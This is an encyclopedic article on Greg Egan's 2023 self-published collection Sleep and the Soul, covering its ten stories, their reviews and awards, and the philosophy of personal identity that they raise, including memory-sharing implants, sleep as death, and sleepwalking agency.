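# Greg Egan's Sleep and the Soul: its stories of mind and identity, and their place in his fiction about uploaded and artificial minds

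## The book, its ten stories and its reviews

*Sleep and the Soul* is a collection of ten science-fiction stories by Greg Egan, an Australian writer born in Perth. On *Greg Egan's Home Page*, he calls himself "a science fiction writer and computer programmer", asks people not to request interviews, and warns that every supposed photograph of him online shows someone else. He writes hard science fiction, which keeps to real or rigorously invented science. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Egan, Greg* ranks him with Ted Chiang as perhaps the field's "most rigorous and challenging author of speculations".

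Egan published the book himself. AustLit, a database of Australian literature, and Apple Books both give the publication date as 1 May 2023, while Goodreads gives 21 April for the Kindle edition. The book is sometimes credited to Subterranean Press, a Michigan firm that published a different Egan book, the retrospective *The Best of Greg Egan*, in 2019. By 2023 Egan was regularly publishing his own books. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction also lists him as the publisher of his previous collection, *Instantiation* (2020), and of the novels *The Book of All Skies* (2021) and *Scale* (2023).

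Nine of the ten stories had already appeared elsewhere, between 2019 and 2022, according to *Russell Letson Reviews Sleep and the Soul by Greg Egan*, written for the science-fiction trade magazine *Locus* shortly before the book came out. The tenth, "Night Running", was still awaiting its first publication.

| Story | First publication | Premise |
|---|---|---|
| "You and Whose Army?" | 2020, *Clarkesworld* (October) | Four brothers share their memories through brain implants until one of them cuts the connection and vanishes |
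| "This Is Not the Way Home" | 2019, *Mission Critical* (anthology) | A honeymooner stranded on the Moon has to get back to Earth without a rocket |
| "Zeitgeber" | 2019, Tor.com (September) | A fifth of humanity stops responding to daylight and lives by private body clocks |
| "Crisis Actors" | 2022, *Tomorrow's Parties* (anthology) | A climate-change denier joins a cyclone rescue team to prove that the disaster is fake |
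| "Sleep and the Soul" | 2021, *Asimov's Science Fiction* (September/October) | In a nineteenth-century America where nobody sleeps, people bury an unconscious man as dead |
| "After Zero" | 2022, *Phase Change* (anthology) | An engineer tries to shade the Earth from space and must win a popularity contest to pay for it |
| "Dream Factory" | 2022 | A student sets out to free a cat from the implant that controls its behaviour |
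| "Light Up the Clouds" | 2021, *Asimov's Science Fiction* | People who live in floating forests try to reach space with a catapult and a glider |
| "Night Running" | 2023, *Asimov's Science Fiction* | A drug lets a programmer get things done in his sleep, and his sleeping self refuses to stop |
| "Solidity" | 2022, *Asimov's Science Fiction* | People and things turn into slightly different ones whenever nobody is watching them |

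Egan is best known for fiction about minds that run on computers, and most of that fiction takes for granted the computational view of consciousness. On this view a mind is a pattern of information processing, so the right computation would be conscious whatever hardware ran it. All that matters about a neuron is which signals it sends in response to the signals it receives. If chips that responded in exactly the same way replaced every neuron in a brain, one by one, the pattern would survive and, according to this argument, so would the mind. Opponents dispute that last step because a computer that simulates a storm doesn't get anyone wet, and they see no reason why a computer that simulates a brain should feel anything.

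An upload is a person's mind transferred to, or copied onto, a computer that then runs it. The usual method is to scan a brain in enough detail to capture how its parts affect one another, then run the resulting model. Publishers Weekly's *The Best of Greg Egan* summarises a slower method from Egan's early stories "Learning to Be Me" and "Closer", in which a device inside the head learns from the brain and eventually replaces it. An artificial mind is one that people make without copying anyone's living brain.

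Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the person who was scanned. This is a case of the problem of personal identity, the problem of what makes someone at one time the same person as someone at another. Some hold that survival requires continuity of consciousness, meaning unbroken awareness. Taken strictly, this implies that nobody survives a general anaesthetic or dreamless sleep. Others hold that survival requires only psychological continuity, the chain of memory, character and intention that links a person's earlier and later selves even across gaps in awareness. On this view people survive sleep, but copying raises a difficulty. If a technician makes two copies of one mind, each is psychologically continuous with the original, yet two different people cannot both be the same person as the original.

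Five of the ten stories are about mind and identity in living brains. "You and Whose Army?" and "Dream Factory" depend on a neural link, an implant that passes information between a brain and a machine or another brain. The title story and "Night Running" deal with lapses of ordinary consciousness, and "Solidity" with whether the people you turn away from are the same people when you turn back. The other five stories are about engineering, climate, belief and body clocks. Neither Letson nor the Goodreads readers who review the stories one by one mention an upload or an artificial mind among the characters. One of those readers comes closest, remarking that "You and Whose Army?" belongs on any list of the ways Egan's villains try to cheat death.

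### The five stories on other subjects

Letson calls three of the five procedurals, stories in which somebody works through a physical problem in detail. In "This Is Not the Way Home", Aisha and her husband win a honeymoon at a Chinese base on the Moon. Radio contact with Earth stops, the crew takes the only return vehicle, and eventually only Aisha and her newborn daughter are left alive. She plans to get home using a skyhook, a long cable in lunar orbit that can pick up a load near the surface and swing it onward, using the cable's motion in place of a rocket. James Wallace Harris, who reviewed the story in *This Is Not the Way Home by Greg Egan* (Classics of Science Fiction, 2020), enjoyed it but thought the plan needed too many lucky breaks in a row. He also minded that Egan never explains why Earth fell silent and leaves it uncertain whether mother and child get home.

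"After Zero" begins in 2060, when clean energy has dealt with carbon emissions but the planet is still dangerously hot. Latifa, who also appears in Egan's earlier story "Zero for Conduct", wants to scatter some of the incoming sunlight with a shield of plasma (electrically charged gas). It would sit at the first Lagrange point, a position between the Earth and Sun where an object keeps pace with the Earth. Funding depends on a public vote. Her chief rival is a nonsensical scheme to send four "chrononauts" back in time to change history, which gets twice as many votes as hers. According to one reader on Goodreads, she prevails by 2072, but not by fair means. In a review also titled *Sleep and the Soul*, the anonymous blogger at Call to Reason found the gaming of the contest much more interesting than the shield.

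The characters of "Light Up the Clouds" are not human and have almost no technology. They live in forests that float in the atmosphere of a gas giant, in a system with two stars. A glider pilot sees something moving unnaturally in the sky and concludes that the "cousins", descendants of people who left long ago, have come back. To meet them, the forest dwellers try to catapult a glider out of the atmosphere. The story divides readers more sharply than any other in the book. One Goodreads reviewer calls it the best of the ten and "maximally Greg Egan", while another compares it to a rough draft without a coherent plot and complains about the pages spent explaining a centrifuge.

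"Crisis Actors" centres on a conspiracy theorist rather than an engineering problem. Carl believes that climate disasters are staged and that organisations fake the deaths to manipulate people's emotions. He joins a rescue group under false pretences and travels with it into the aftermath of a cyclone to look for evidence of fakery. He finds none, and Letson notes that the failure only confirms him in his delusion. Carl's father has fallen for a cure-all supplement and rejects any criticism of it. Carl recognises his father's mistake but is sure that nobody could ever fool *him*. SFRA Review's *Tomorrow's Parties* (2026) singles out the story as "an unsettling look" at conspiracy-minded people confronting immovable realities. Call to Reason's blogger liked its idea best in the collection but objected that Carl thinks like one of Egan's usual super-rational engineers. That seems less of a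 fault than it sounds, because Carl uses his careful reasoning and elaborate security precautions to protect a conclusion he reached before he set out.

"Zeitgeber" (2019) is the hardest of the five to classify. The title is the biologists' word for an outside cue, chiefly daylight, that keeps the body clock in time with the world. Six-year-old Emma wakes her father at a quarter past midnight and demands breakfast. Her body clock no longer responds to any such cue, and it drifts by about five minutes a day against everyone else's. Her mother, Laura, works out that Emma can cope with school only when she wakes between four and seven in the morning, which is an eighth of the day, and so will have five good weeks in every forty.

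The condition spreads. A crane operator on one of Laura's building sites falls asleep with his hand on the lever, and three people die. The worldwide toll passes half a million. Emma's father, Sam, a mathematics teacher, helps set up schools that stay open all night for the "runners", as people with free-running clocks are called. Then a gang called the Time Thieves claims responsibility and offers governments the cure, with bids starting at a trillion dollars. As proof, it releases the key to an encrypted description of the symptoms that it had posted six months before the first reported cases. A brain implant also plays a minor part in the plot, as an expensive treatment that Emma does not want.

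The last third comes closer to the book's other theme than the premise suggests. Governments quietly pay, and a daily pill puts the runners back on daytime hours. They have passed the clinical tests of sleep and body temperature, but Sam's best students can no longer follow simple algebra. Emma, now nine, tells him that she feels "tired, but not sleepy", as if someone had dragged her out of bed at midnight. Laura, who faked an illness for three months at about that age, suspects Emma is sulking.

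So Sam proposes an experiment. Laura will choose a night without warning, hide the clocks, wake Emma and ask what time it is in her head. Before Laura agrees, Sam makes her commit to what the answer will mean. Emma, half asleep, says it is ten past ten in the morning. Sam's watch, which has a second display that follows Emma's old cycle, reads 10:13.

A blind guess would fall within five minutes of the right time about once in 144 tries, so a single trial is decent evidence, though it cannot rule out that the child was secretly keeping count. It is enough for Laura, who weeps and apologises. Call to Reason's blogger saw "no deeper point" in the story, which is hard to reconcile with that scene. The pill had synchronised everything the doctors measured but not something that only Emma could report, and her parents needed a way to check her report without having to trust her. The story also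 pairs well with "Crisis Actors", because Laura says in advance what would change her mind and then changes it, while Carl does neither.

### Reviews and awards

Letson's warm review in the March 2023 issue of *Locus* is the only substantial review of the whole book in the trade press. By then he had reviewed seven of Egan's collections over nearly three decades. He is struck by how steady the ethical and social concerns have remained, along with the "relentless pursuit of philosophical questions", and he concludes that "these variations on themes never get old." The patient, cooperative engineering in "Light Up the Clouds" reminds him of the towers and bridges in *Phoresis* and *The Book of All Skies*, and he sees people in "Solidity" banding together to keep society running much as they do in *Perihelion Summer*. Most of the review summarizes the stories' premises, and Letson says little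 about whether individual stories succeed.

The blogger at Call to Reason, a long-standing Egan fan, is less enthusiastic. The blogger finds the ideas interesting but so small that some would suit a blog post better than a story, and says that Egan's plain storytelling, without twists, leaves a reader wondering "is that it?" The blogger was glad to have read the book but doubts that it will win Egan new fans.

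The two verdicts are compatible, because Letson is judging a body of work and the blogger is judging ten separate stories. Harris had made much the same complaint as the blogger about "This Is Not the Way Home" three years before the book came out. On Goodreads, one reader describes most of the collection as "notes toward a short story", and another thinks that several endings read as though Egan had lost interest. A third, who loved only "Light Up the Clouds" and "Solidity", noticed that the stories they liked seemed to be the longest and wondered whether they needed the time to grow fond of the characters. If that is right, the ideas are large enough but some of the stories are too short, which is the reverse of the blogger's diagnosis.

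Ordinary readers mostly like the book. Of the 311 ratings shown on Goodreads, about three quarters are four or five stars and only six are below three. Many of these readers were presumably admirers already, since few people would find a self-published collection by an author who avoids publicity unless they were looking for it. The ratings are therefore weak evidence of what a newcomer would think.

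Other signed reviews cover single stories as published in magazines. Silverwolf (2020), in *Clarkesworld #169, October 2020*, called "You and Whose Army?" a "complex, sophisticated tale" and found both the brothers' psychology and the technology believable. Wallace (2021), in *'Sleep and the Soul' review*, had thought of Egan as a modern Arthur C. Clarke or Isaac Asimov and was surprised to find him writing alternate history.

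The awards and nominations also went to individual stories. "Solidity" has done best. It won Japan's Seiun Award in 2024, after coming eighth for best novelette in the 2023 Locus Awards and fifth in the *Asimov's* readers' poll that year. "This Is Not the Way Home" was a Seiun nominee in 2021, and "Light Up the Clouds" came fourth in the *Asimov's* poll in 2022. Author Wars' *Sleep and the Soul* page records a Locus poll nomination for the title story as best novella. The sales description calls Egan a "Hugo Award-winning author", but he won that Hugo for "Oceanic", a 1998 story that is not in this book.

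## Brains connected to machines: "You and Whose Army?" and "Dream Factory"

The four brothers in "You and Whose Army?", Rufus, Caius, Silus and Linus, are quadruplets, though Letson calls them identical triplets. Their parents belonged to a cult that wanted to connect many brains into a single hive mind. Aboard a ship named the *Physalia*, the cult gave the boys neural links to make them the first parts of that mind. The name suits the plan, since *Physalia* is the genus of the Portuguese man o' war, which looks like one jellyfish but is a colony of small animals that cannot live apart. Burnham (2021), in *Karen Burnham Reviews Short Fiction*, describes the cult as defunct by the time of the story. The brothers are now adults, and their implants, which Silverwolf notes are illegal, still work.

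The link operates at night. A sleeping brain normally consolidates the day just past, turning some of the day's experiences into lasting memories. Each brother's brain does this with his own day and, using data from the link, with the other three brothers' days. In the morning he remembers having been all four of them, as if he had lived each day himself.

Distance adds a delay. Suppose Caius lives ten hours ahead of Rufus, and Rufus quarrels with a friend at ten on Monday evening. An hour later Rufus goes to sleep and his brain stores the quarrel. For Caius, the quarrel took place at eight on Tuesday morning, when he was already awake, so he spends Tuesday unaware of it. When he wakes at seven on Wednesday morning, 23 hours after the quarrel, he remembers having quarrelled with the friend himself. If Rufus apologises on Tuesday evening, Caius won't remember the apology until Thursday.

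A castle that Linus imagined did not reach his brothers, so the link between them seems to carry what one of them lived through better than what he made up. The others may know where Linus went on Monday and whom he met without knowing what he was thinking about on the way home.

The plot starts when Linus shuts off his link without warning and vanishes. The others cannot tell whether he left freely or somebody has harmed him, and Rufus goes to look for him. Burnham, who has written a book about Egan, enjoyed the detective work, including "a bit of shameless social media manipulation". The brothers convince themselves that a billionaire in his nineties who is obsessed with immortality is using Linus for his own ends. The theory is plausible, because a man who fears death has an obvious reason to be interested in people whose memories would outlast any one of their bodies.

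Burnham thinks the brothers go slightly off the rails at this point, and that Linus has far more going on than they suspected. Silverwolf calls the closing twist in his motive unexpected but believable. Neither reviewer reveals it, though Letson hints that part of the answer lies in what it takes to be one's own person. SF Magazines' review of *The Year’s Top Hard Science Fiction Stories #5*, an anthology that reprinted the story, rates it as good but doesn't place it among the standouts.

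### One person or four

The brothers are a hard case for the view that survival requires only psychological continuity. On Tuesday morning Rufus remembers Monday from the inside both as himself and as Linus, equally vividly. If remembering a day in that way makes him the person who lived it, he is the same person as both Monday's Rufus and Monday's Linus. Those two must then have been one person, although they spent the day apart and neither knew what the other was doing. This differs from a technician copying a mind twice, which gives two people a claim to one past, because each of the four brothers has a claim to four pasts.

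The cult would presumably have accepted the conclusion and said that the brothers are one person with four bodies. This is less absurd than it sounds, because a person can evidently survive some gaps in what he knows about himself. Nobody has all of their memories available at once, and a man who has forgotten last night's quarrel still took part in it. But during the day the brothers have four separate streams of awareness at once, and if Silus breaks his arm, the other three feel nothing. Each brother also makes his own decisions, which the others learn about only afterwards, if at all.

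The alternative is to deny that such memories make anyone the same person. Philosophers would call Rufus's memory of Linus's Monday a quasi-memory, a recollection from the inside of an experience that someone had, though not necessarily the person recalling it. On this account, Rufus quasi-remembers Linus's day without ever having been Linus, and something else must make him Rufus, perhaps his brain or the intentions and private thoughts that the brothers don't share. This fits the story better, because Linus planned a disappearance that surprised all three of his brothers, which he could hardly have done if the four of them were one person.

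When Linus leaves, his brothers keep the memories they have already received from him, but each loses a quarter of what he would otherwise have gone on to remember. Linus also stops receiving their memories. The brothers lose more than the family of a man who stops phoning, because they have treated Linus's experiences as their own since childhood. The story's title, a playground taunt for someone who makes a threat with no one to back him up, fits Linus now that he has given up the three brothers who always supported him.

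Still, the case for letting him go is strong. He never agreed to the link, because the cult gave it to him when he was a child. If he had a duty to stay connected, he would have to let three other people remember his private life for as long as he lived, and it is hard to see how anyone could owe that, even to a brother. The most his brothers can reasonably ask for is notice. A two-line note from Linus would have given them some evidence that he left freely, although a kidnapper could have dictated it.

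The brothers' partners have had less say than any of the four. If a woman who knows nothing about the link spends the night with Rufus and tells him something she has never told anyone else, within a day or so three men she has never met will remember it, along with her voice, the room and her body. An ordinary lover could promise not to talk and keep his promise, but Rufus would break his by falling asleep. He therefore can't defend himself by saying that anyone who confides in a lover takes the risk that he will talk. Because the implants are illegal, he has a motive for secrecy, but the secrecy that protects him harms her. Nor would it help him to say that the four of them are really one person, because then she is mistaken about who is in bed with her.

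### "Closer" and the limits of sharing

Egan had written about a similar experiment on a couple almost thirty years earlier in "Closer", first published in the Australian magazine *Eidolon* (Egan, 1992). Michael, a news editor, accepts that other people exist but is troubled that he cannot know what existing is like for them. His partner Sian, a communications engineer, thinks the wish to know makes no sense. She says you would need the other person's memories, personality and body, and then you would just be that person and "you wouldn't know anything".

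Michael and Sian try anyway, removing one difference between them after another. Like almost everyone in their world, both switched at eighteen from their brains to a "jewel", the device that learns to take the brain's place, so changing bodies requires only a modest adjustment to it. First they swap bodies for three months, and Michael finds out what it is like for *him* to have Sian's body, which was never what he wanted to know. Then they live as two women, each with Sian's body. He feels closer to her than ever, until he realises that he has been living with the woman he loves while she has been living with "a walking parody of herself". After that they live as two men, each with Michael's body.

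Finally they pay a researcher, Craig Bentley, for eight hours with identical minds. The transition takes twenty minutes. In the first ten, Michael and Sian gain equal access to each other's memories, and in the second ten Bentley gradually moves them towards a compromise personality. He then blacks them out to put the two jewels into exactly the same state. They wake alone, in identical robot bodies and matched rooms. Bentley has removed the videophones because two simultaneous calls to the same number would not get the same result, and that difference would make the minds diverge.

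The next few pages have a single first-person narrator, who remembers having been both people and thinks of the two robots as copies of one self. That self lasts only as long as the rooms match. Out of boredom, the narrator considers throwing a paper plane or smashing the mirror. The two planes would fly differently, or the two mirrors would break differently, leaving two people with different memories. By that standard, Egan's four brothers become four people again soon after waking, since they wake up in different places and go about different business.

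The merged mind cannot answer Michael's question by comparing his memories with Sian's. Neither set feels strange, but any mind has to remember in its own terms, and it might make even a radically different kind of consciousness seem familiar. The same doubt applies to Rufus. He remembers Linus's Monday with his own brain, so he may be remembering what that Monday would have been like for him. The brothers are about as favourable a case as possible, since they are the same age and have shared memories since childhood, and Michael himself finds it extravagant to suppose that minds with the same basic structure could differ so deeply. These points reduce the doubt without removing it.

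While their memories are merging, the couple notice that they already shared some of them. Michael sees an image from Sian's childhood and asks whether it is her memory or his own reconstruction of a story she once told him. Sian is not certain either, because she often comes to remember telling a story more clearly than the event. This makes remembering something less distinct from hearing about it, since anyone's memory of their past is partly a memory of how they have described it. The distinction is still too strong for this to help Rufus with his partner, who has never described anything to anyone else.

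The couple also find a weakness in Bentley's method. He promises to restore their separate personalities afterwards without altering their memories of the eight hours. But a jewel is a neural network, and the same connections store memories and shape behavior, so he cannot cleanly separate the two. Their worry proves justified when Michael comes out of the experiment wanting a lover he cannot see through, as Sian always has.

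If memory and character are that hard to separate, sharing memories every night would also have made the brothers' characters a little more alike. This is the best argument that they were turning into one person, and it would give any of them a reason to get out while he still could, whatever Linus's own reason may be.

Michael and Sian last a week. They have nothing to forgive, because each completely understands everything the other has done, but they find this smothering, and being together feels like being alone. The brothers have the opposite problem, because even after years of sharing one another's memories, three of them still have to look for the fourth to find out what he wanted.

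### A cat with no choice but to love it

In "Dream Factory", the implant is in a cat, Pawpaw, who cannot discuss it, complain about it or turn it off. His owners, who fitted him with electrodes and a collar, are the foolish roommates of James, a computer-science student who is broke, overworked and short of sleep. According to Silverwolf (2022), in *Clarkesworld #187, April 2022*, implants of this kind stop pet cats from chasing their natural prey and let owners make them perform tricks. There is an audience for the tricks because "petfluencers" have real power in the story's world.

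Letson's description of Pawpaw as a "programmable fur puppet" captures only part of what is wrong. If the electrodes only moved his muscles, Pawpaw might dance for the camera while desperate to get away. But a passage Letson quotes from the story suggests that they also control his feelings. It says that if you dress the cat up as Santa and put him on YouTube, "he'll have no choice but to love every minute of it."

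Forcing an animal to do something overrides its wishes without changing them. A frightened cat in a costume struggles, and runs once its owner lets go. Its distress is a large part of the harm and also the evidence for it. Altering what the cat enjoys stops the struggle, which leaves an observer with no visible sign of harm. The altered cat purrs and comes back for more, and if the product works as described, its enjoyment is real.

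Anyone who thinks an animal's welfare depends only on its pleasure and suffering would have to call this an improvement. Douglas Adams joked about this argument in his novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), where a cow bred to want to be eaten recommends parts of itself to the diners. One guest is horrified, but another replies that this is better than eating an animal that doesn't want to be eaten, and as far as suffering goes, he is plainly right.

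Pawpaw's owners cannot use that defence as easily. The cow never had other wishes to overwrite, but Pawpaw was already a cat with wants of his own when somebody put electrodes in his brain. His present contentment cannot count as consent to the procedure, because the procedure produced it. Otherwise, people could justify doing anything to any creature, as long as they made it glad afterwards.

Silverwolf reports that the protagonists object to the distortion of cats' normal behaviour, which suggests a second complaint, that a good life for a cat consists partly in doing what cats do, whether or not the cat would miss it. This complaint is easier to attack. People have long changed what cats want by breeding and neutering them, and few owners think they have wronged their pets. A cat that doesn't hunt also spares many birds. These are decent reasons to interfere somewhat with a cat's instincts,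 but they don't justify the Santa costume, which serves only the people who film it and watch it.

Pawpaw looks like a happy cat to an owner, so James turns to the cat's dreams to find what its appearance doesn't show. He uses Pawpaw to develop an app that shows pets' dreams, hoping people will see how foolish it is to meddle with their animals' brains. Silverwolf describes the images on the screen as a visual analogy for what the cat experiences. They could hardly be more than that, since the viewer is a human looking at pictures, and even Michael, who had Sian's memories, could not be sure he understood her consciousness. Pawpaw also cannot correct the images or say anything that a person could check, whereas Sam in "Zeitgeber" could check what Emma said about her inner clock against his watch.

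The app persuades some owners to leave their cats' natures alone. But after a famous pop singer recommends it, it goes viral and more cats end up with implants, presumably because nobody can watch a cat's dreams without first putting electrodes in its brain. James has given people a new and more sentimental reason to get the implants he wanted them to stop using. He responds by working on a fake app that he hopes will undermine the real one's success, and he and his allies have to carry out the sabotage without being discovered. The fake has a fair chance of working, because cats can't describe their dreams and the public has no easy way to tell a real dream from an invented one.

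Silverwolf, who signs the review as an "ailurophile", or cat lover, found the technology unusually plausible and admired Egan's grasp of how social media changes a culture. The hack is one of several cases in the collection where sympathetic characters get results by manipulating the public. Rufus does it to trace his brother, and Latifa wins her funding contest by unfair means in "After Zero". James's case is the most awkward of the three, because he objects to people interfering with a cat's mind without its agreement, yet his remedy is to deceive a great many cat owners. Deceiving them is the lesser wrong, since they keep their own wishes and may eventually find out what he did, while Pawpaw can do neither as long as the collar works.

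## Sleep, interruption and remaining the same person: "Sleep and the Soul", "Night Running" and "Solidity"

Jesse Sloss, the hero of the title story, is knocked unconscious by a blow to the head in an accident at work. People in his America never or hardly ever sleep, so his neighbours take him for dead and bury him. He wakes in his coffin, digs himself out and goes to his parents' house, but they turn on him, believing he is a demon in their dead son's body. According to Horton (2021), in *Rich Horton Reviews Short Fiction*, only Jesse's fiancée believes in him. The two of them escape to New York, where he takes a false name because some people would gladly bury him again.

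The reviewers disagree about when the story is set. The blogger at Call to Reason puts it in the early twentieth century. Silverwolf, in *Asimov's, September/October 2021*, puts it in the first half of the nineteenth century but also praises its portrait of the 1850s. Wallace places it in Vermont just after Congress passed the Fugitive Slave Act in 1850. His date is the best supported, because Egan mentions the Act by name. The Act required officials and citizens to help return people who had escaped from slavery, even if they had reached a state that had abolished it.

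The horror of sleep has a religious basis. Horton explains that in this world's Christianity, Jesus survived three days on the Cross without falling asleep. Staying awake is therefore holy. To these Christians, the Jesus of our gospels, who died and rose on the third day, would look much like Jesse.

### The case for burying Jesse

Theology aside, the townspeople believe that a person lasts only as long as their awareness is unbroken. Since unconsciousness breaks it, they think whoever wakes up afterwards is somebody else.

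An interruption in consciousness can take away evidence that someone is the same person without making him a different person. The Call to Reason blogger says that people who never sleep know they are still themselves by their continuous stream of consciousness, so it is easy to see why they would doubt that a sleeper wakes as the same person. But when Jesse wakes, he has lost only one kind of evidence that he is Jesse. He still has the rest, including his memories of his life and his ability to find his way home.

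Experience also seems to support the townspeople, because they bury people who lose consciousness and so almost never see anyone come back. If someone does come back, they consider that person possessed, so no return could ever show that a person had survived. Letson compares their contorted reasoning to Carl's in "Crisis Actors".

The second premise is open to doubt. Descartes held that the soul always thinks, even in the deepest sleep, and that we forget those thoughts. John Locke replied in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that "every drowsy nod" shakes this doctrine, but an experience that leaves no memory is hard to tell from no experience. In 1977 the anaesthetist Michael Tunstall described a way to look for the difference during surgery. A tight cuff keeps the muscle-relaxing drug out of one forearm, and some patients who seem completely unconscious will squeeze a hand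 when asked, then remember nothing. So Jesse might have been dimly aware the whole time he was in his coffin. If he was, he would still be Jesse by the townspeople's own standard, though he could never prove it.

If the first premise is true, someone who sleeps every night and lives to seventy would be about 25,000 people, each lasting less than a day, and none of them would have a selfish reason to plan for the next day. If police arrested a man on Tuesday for a murder committed on Monday, he could truthfully say that he hadn't existed at the time.

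Sleepers cannot refute the theory that sleep ends a person by pointing out that they have always woken up as themselves, because anyone who wakes with yesterday's memories will feel like yesterday's person, whether or not that person still exists. Unlike Jesse's neighbours, sleepers have a whole way of life in which promises, debts and marriages last through the night. That isn't proof either, but a theory that implies all of these end whenever someone falls asleep needs strong support, and this one rests on little more than a sense that consciousness should have no gaps.

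The main rival theory is that psychological continuity is enough to make someone the same person. Locke held that a person's identity reaches as far back as their consciousness can, even if there are gaps. Thomas Reid found a flaw in this theory in 1785. An old general may remember capturing a flag as a young officer, and the officer may have remembered a beating he got as a boy, although the general has forgotten it. If memory makes people the same, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy.

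Derek Parfit repaired the theory in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) by allowing identity to run through a chain of overlapping strong connections. He counts two selves a day apart as strongly connected if they share at least half as many memories, intentions, beliefs and other traits as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. The general is therefore linked to the boy through the officer. Jesse needs only one link. He may have lost a few minutes around the accident, but the man who climbs out of the grave remembers the same parents, fiancée and trade as the man who went to work.

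Jesse's parents could answer that a demon would know all this too. No question would settle the matter, since they could attribute any good answer to the demon's cleverness. Many defenders of psychological continuity offer a reply of sorts by requiring that memories have the right cause. A demon would have stolen copies of Jesse's memories, while Jesse's own come from the brain that formed them. That brain also kept him breathing while he was unconscious, so he survives according to philosophers such as Eric Olson, who think that a person is a living human animal and survives as long as the animal does.

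A theory of identity can also keep the stream of consciousness at its centre without implying that people die when they fall asleep. Barry Dainton argues in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008) that a person survives as long as their capacity for a single stream of experience continues, and a sleeping brain has that capacity even when it isn't using it. This seems the best version of what Jesse's neighbours believe, and it implies that Jesse survives.

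Even if they were right, they would have proved only that the man at the door is a new person who came into existence about an hour ago, with someone else's memories and no home. They would need a separate reason to think he is a demon, and without one they would have no excuse for burying him.

### Anaesthesia, slavery and the plot

People who equate unconsciousness with death should refuse ether and endure surgery awake, because they would expect the ether to kill them and leave a stranger in their place. Jesse is a living counterexample, which makes him useful to a dentist experimenting with anaesthesia. Silverwolf says that Jesse becomes involved with this dentist and with a showman, whom one reader on Goodreads' *Asimov's Science Fiction September/October 2021* page names as P. T. Barnum. The real history of anaesthesia also involves a dentist and a showman. In December 1844 Horace Wells,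 a dentist in Hartford, Connecticut, went to a travelling showman's exhibition of laughing gas and saw a man gash his leg without seeming to feel it. The next day Wells inhaled the gas and had a colleague pull one of his teeth. The same Goodreads reader says that Jesse happens to start a new phase in medicine, but doesn't say how.

Letson mentions that slaveholders also use the belief to justify slavery. According to another Goodreads reader, Oleksandr Zholud, defenders of slavery conclude that Africans have no souls because they still sleep.

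This is a bad argument even for people who accept its theology. A woman who wakes up every morning knowing her children, her work and what she promised last week is strong evidence that a person can survive a gap in awareness. Slaveholders themselves assume that people remain the same after sleeping. An owner who has a man taught to shoe horses on Monday expects him to know how on Tuesday. The Fugitive Slave Act makes no sense unless the man in custody is the man who ran away, perhaps a thousand nights earlier. An owner who replies that he is only reclaiming a body, whoever is in it, as he would a stray horse, is assuming that the man is livestock, which the argument about souls was supposed to establish.

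When people in New York find out who Jesse is, he has to choose between becoming a sideshow attraction for Barnum and joining a movement against the prejudice. He chooses the movement and goes on the lecture circuit. Horton reads the movement as a fairly open parallel to abolitionism, and Wallace thinks the story is most interesting where the two causes meet. The parallel is limited because Jesse is white and can live as he likes as long as nobody recognises him, whereas a slave-catcher could stop a black man in the same street for his colour alone.

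The Call to Reason blogger thought the premise neat but the hunting of Jesse by bigots "both obvious and too much". That is fair to the opening, where it is predictable that superstitious neighbours would turn on a man who climbs out of his grave. The criticism is less fair to the later part, because Jesse's enemies matter less there than the people who have a use for him. Wallace admired Jesse's development most, although a Goodreads reader found the characters forgettable. Horton notes that Egan leaves Jesse's story unresolved, and would welcome a sequel.

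Zholud makes the more basic objection that he cannot believe in such a world at all. People who never slept would have 50% more waking hours than we do, and it is hard to believe that their history would still have produced Barnum and the Fugitive Slave Act when ours did. Wallace compares the story to Ted Chiang's "Omphalos", in which the world looks much like ours although one of its basic laws is different. That seems the right way to read it, because Egan changes one fact about human beings and keeps everything else the same, as philosophers do in thought experiments. A more realistic history would have made the effect of that change harder to see.

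### Luke asleep and Luke awake

"Night Running" takes place in Australia in the very near future. Luke, an exhausted junior programmer, starts taking Fibrofilamide, an invented drug that lets people carry out routine tasks while they are asleep. Letson says that Luke uses it off-label, while Houghton, in *Asimov’s, March/April 2023*, calls it an over-the-counter drug. Both can be right, because people can take an over-the-counter drug for an unapproved purpose. Luke is careful and systematic, and for a while he fits more than a day's worth of activity into each day, including long runs, and still gets enough sleep.

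Luke then tries to go back to normal but can't. His sleeping self carries on and gets round every obstacle he sets up while awake, however elaborate. Houghton describes him as addicted and under the medicine's control. Letson attributes more of it to Luke himself, who is "as clever and determined asleep as awake". Letson seems closer to the truth, because a drug can produce a craving but can't make plans, and whatever outwits Luke is using his own intelligence.

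People often struggle against themselves without being two people. The economist Thomas Schelling, in an essay on what he called "egonomics" (1978), discussed people who put the alarm clock across the room so that they can't switch it off without getting up. In the evening they try to thwart what they will want in the morning, and most of Luke's precautions must be more ambitious versions of this. But someone who gets up to silence the alarm remembers why he put it there, so he can feel the pull of both sides and decide between them. Luke apparently never feels both at once, so he can't weigh one against the other.

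How separate Luke and the sleeper are depends on what each remembers. The sleeper presumably knows what Luke did during the day, since he anticipates Luke's precautions. If Luke remembers nothing of the night, his case raises the same problem as copying a person, except that the copies take turns in one body instead of having one each. Luke at bedtime has two continuations: the sleeper, who remembers the evening and gets up to run, and the man who wakes in the morning and remembers the evening but not the run.

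Locke imagined a similar case. He wrote that if Socrates awake and Socrates asleep do not share a consciousness, they are not the same person, and punishing one for what the other thought would be as unjust as punishing a man for what his twin did. In 1987 a Canadian man, Kenneth Parks, drove about 23 kilometres to the home of his parents-in-law, killed his mother-in-law and badly injured his father-in-law. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking. A jury acquitted him, and the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the verdict in 1992. The outcome was similar to what Locke's argument would require, but the law accepted that Parks had not acted voluntarily, rather than treating the sleeper as a second person.

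That excuse would not work so well for Luke. He kept taking the drug on purpose and knew roughly what he would do under it, so he bears some responsibility for the near disasters that Houghton mentions. The sleeper also acts as an agent in his own right, pursuing an aim against opposition. There are probably two agents here but hardly more than one person, since they share the same skills, tastes and past up to the first dose. If the drug kept them apart for years, it would become increasingly hard to call them one person.

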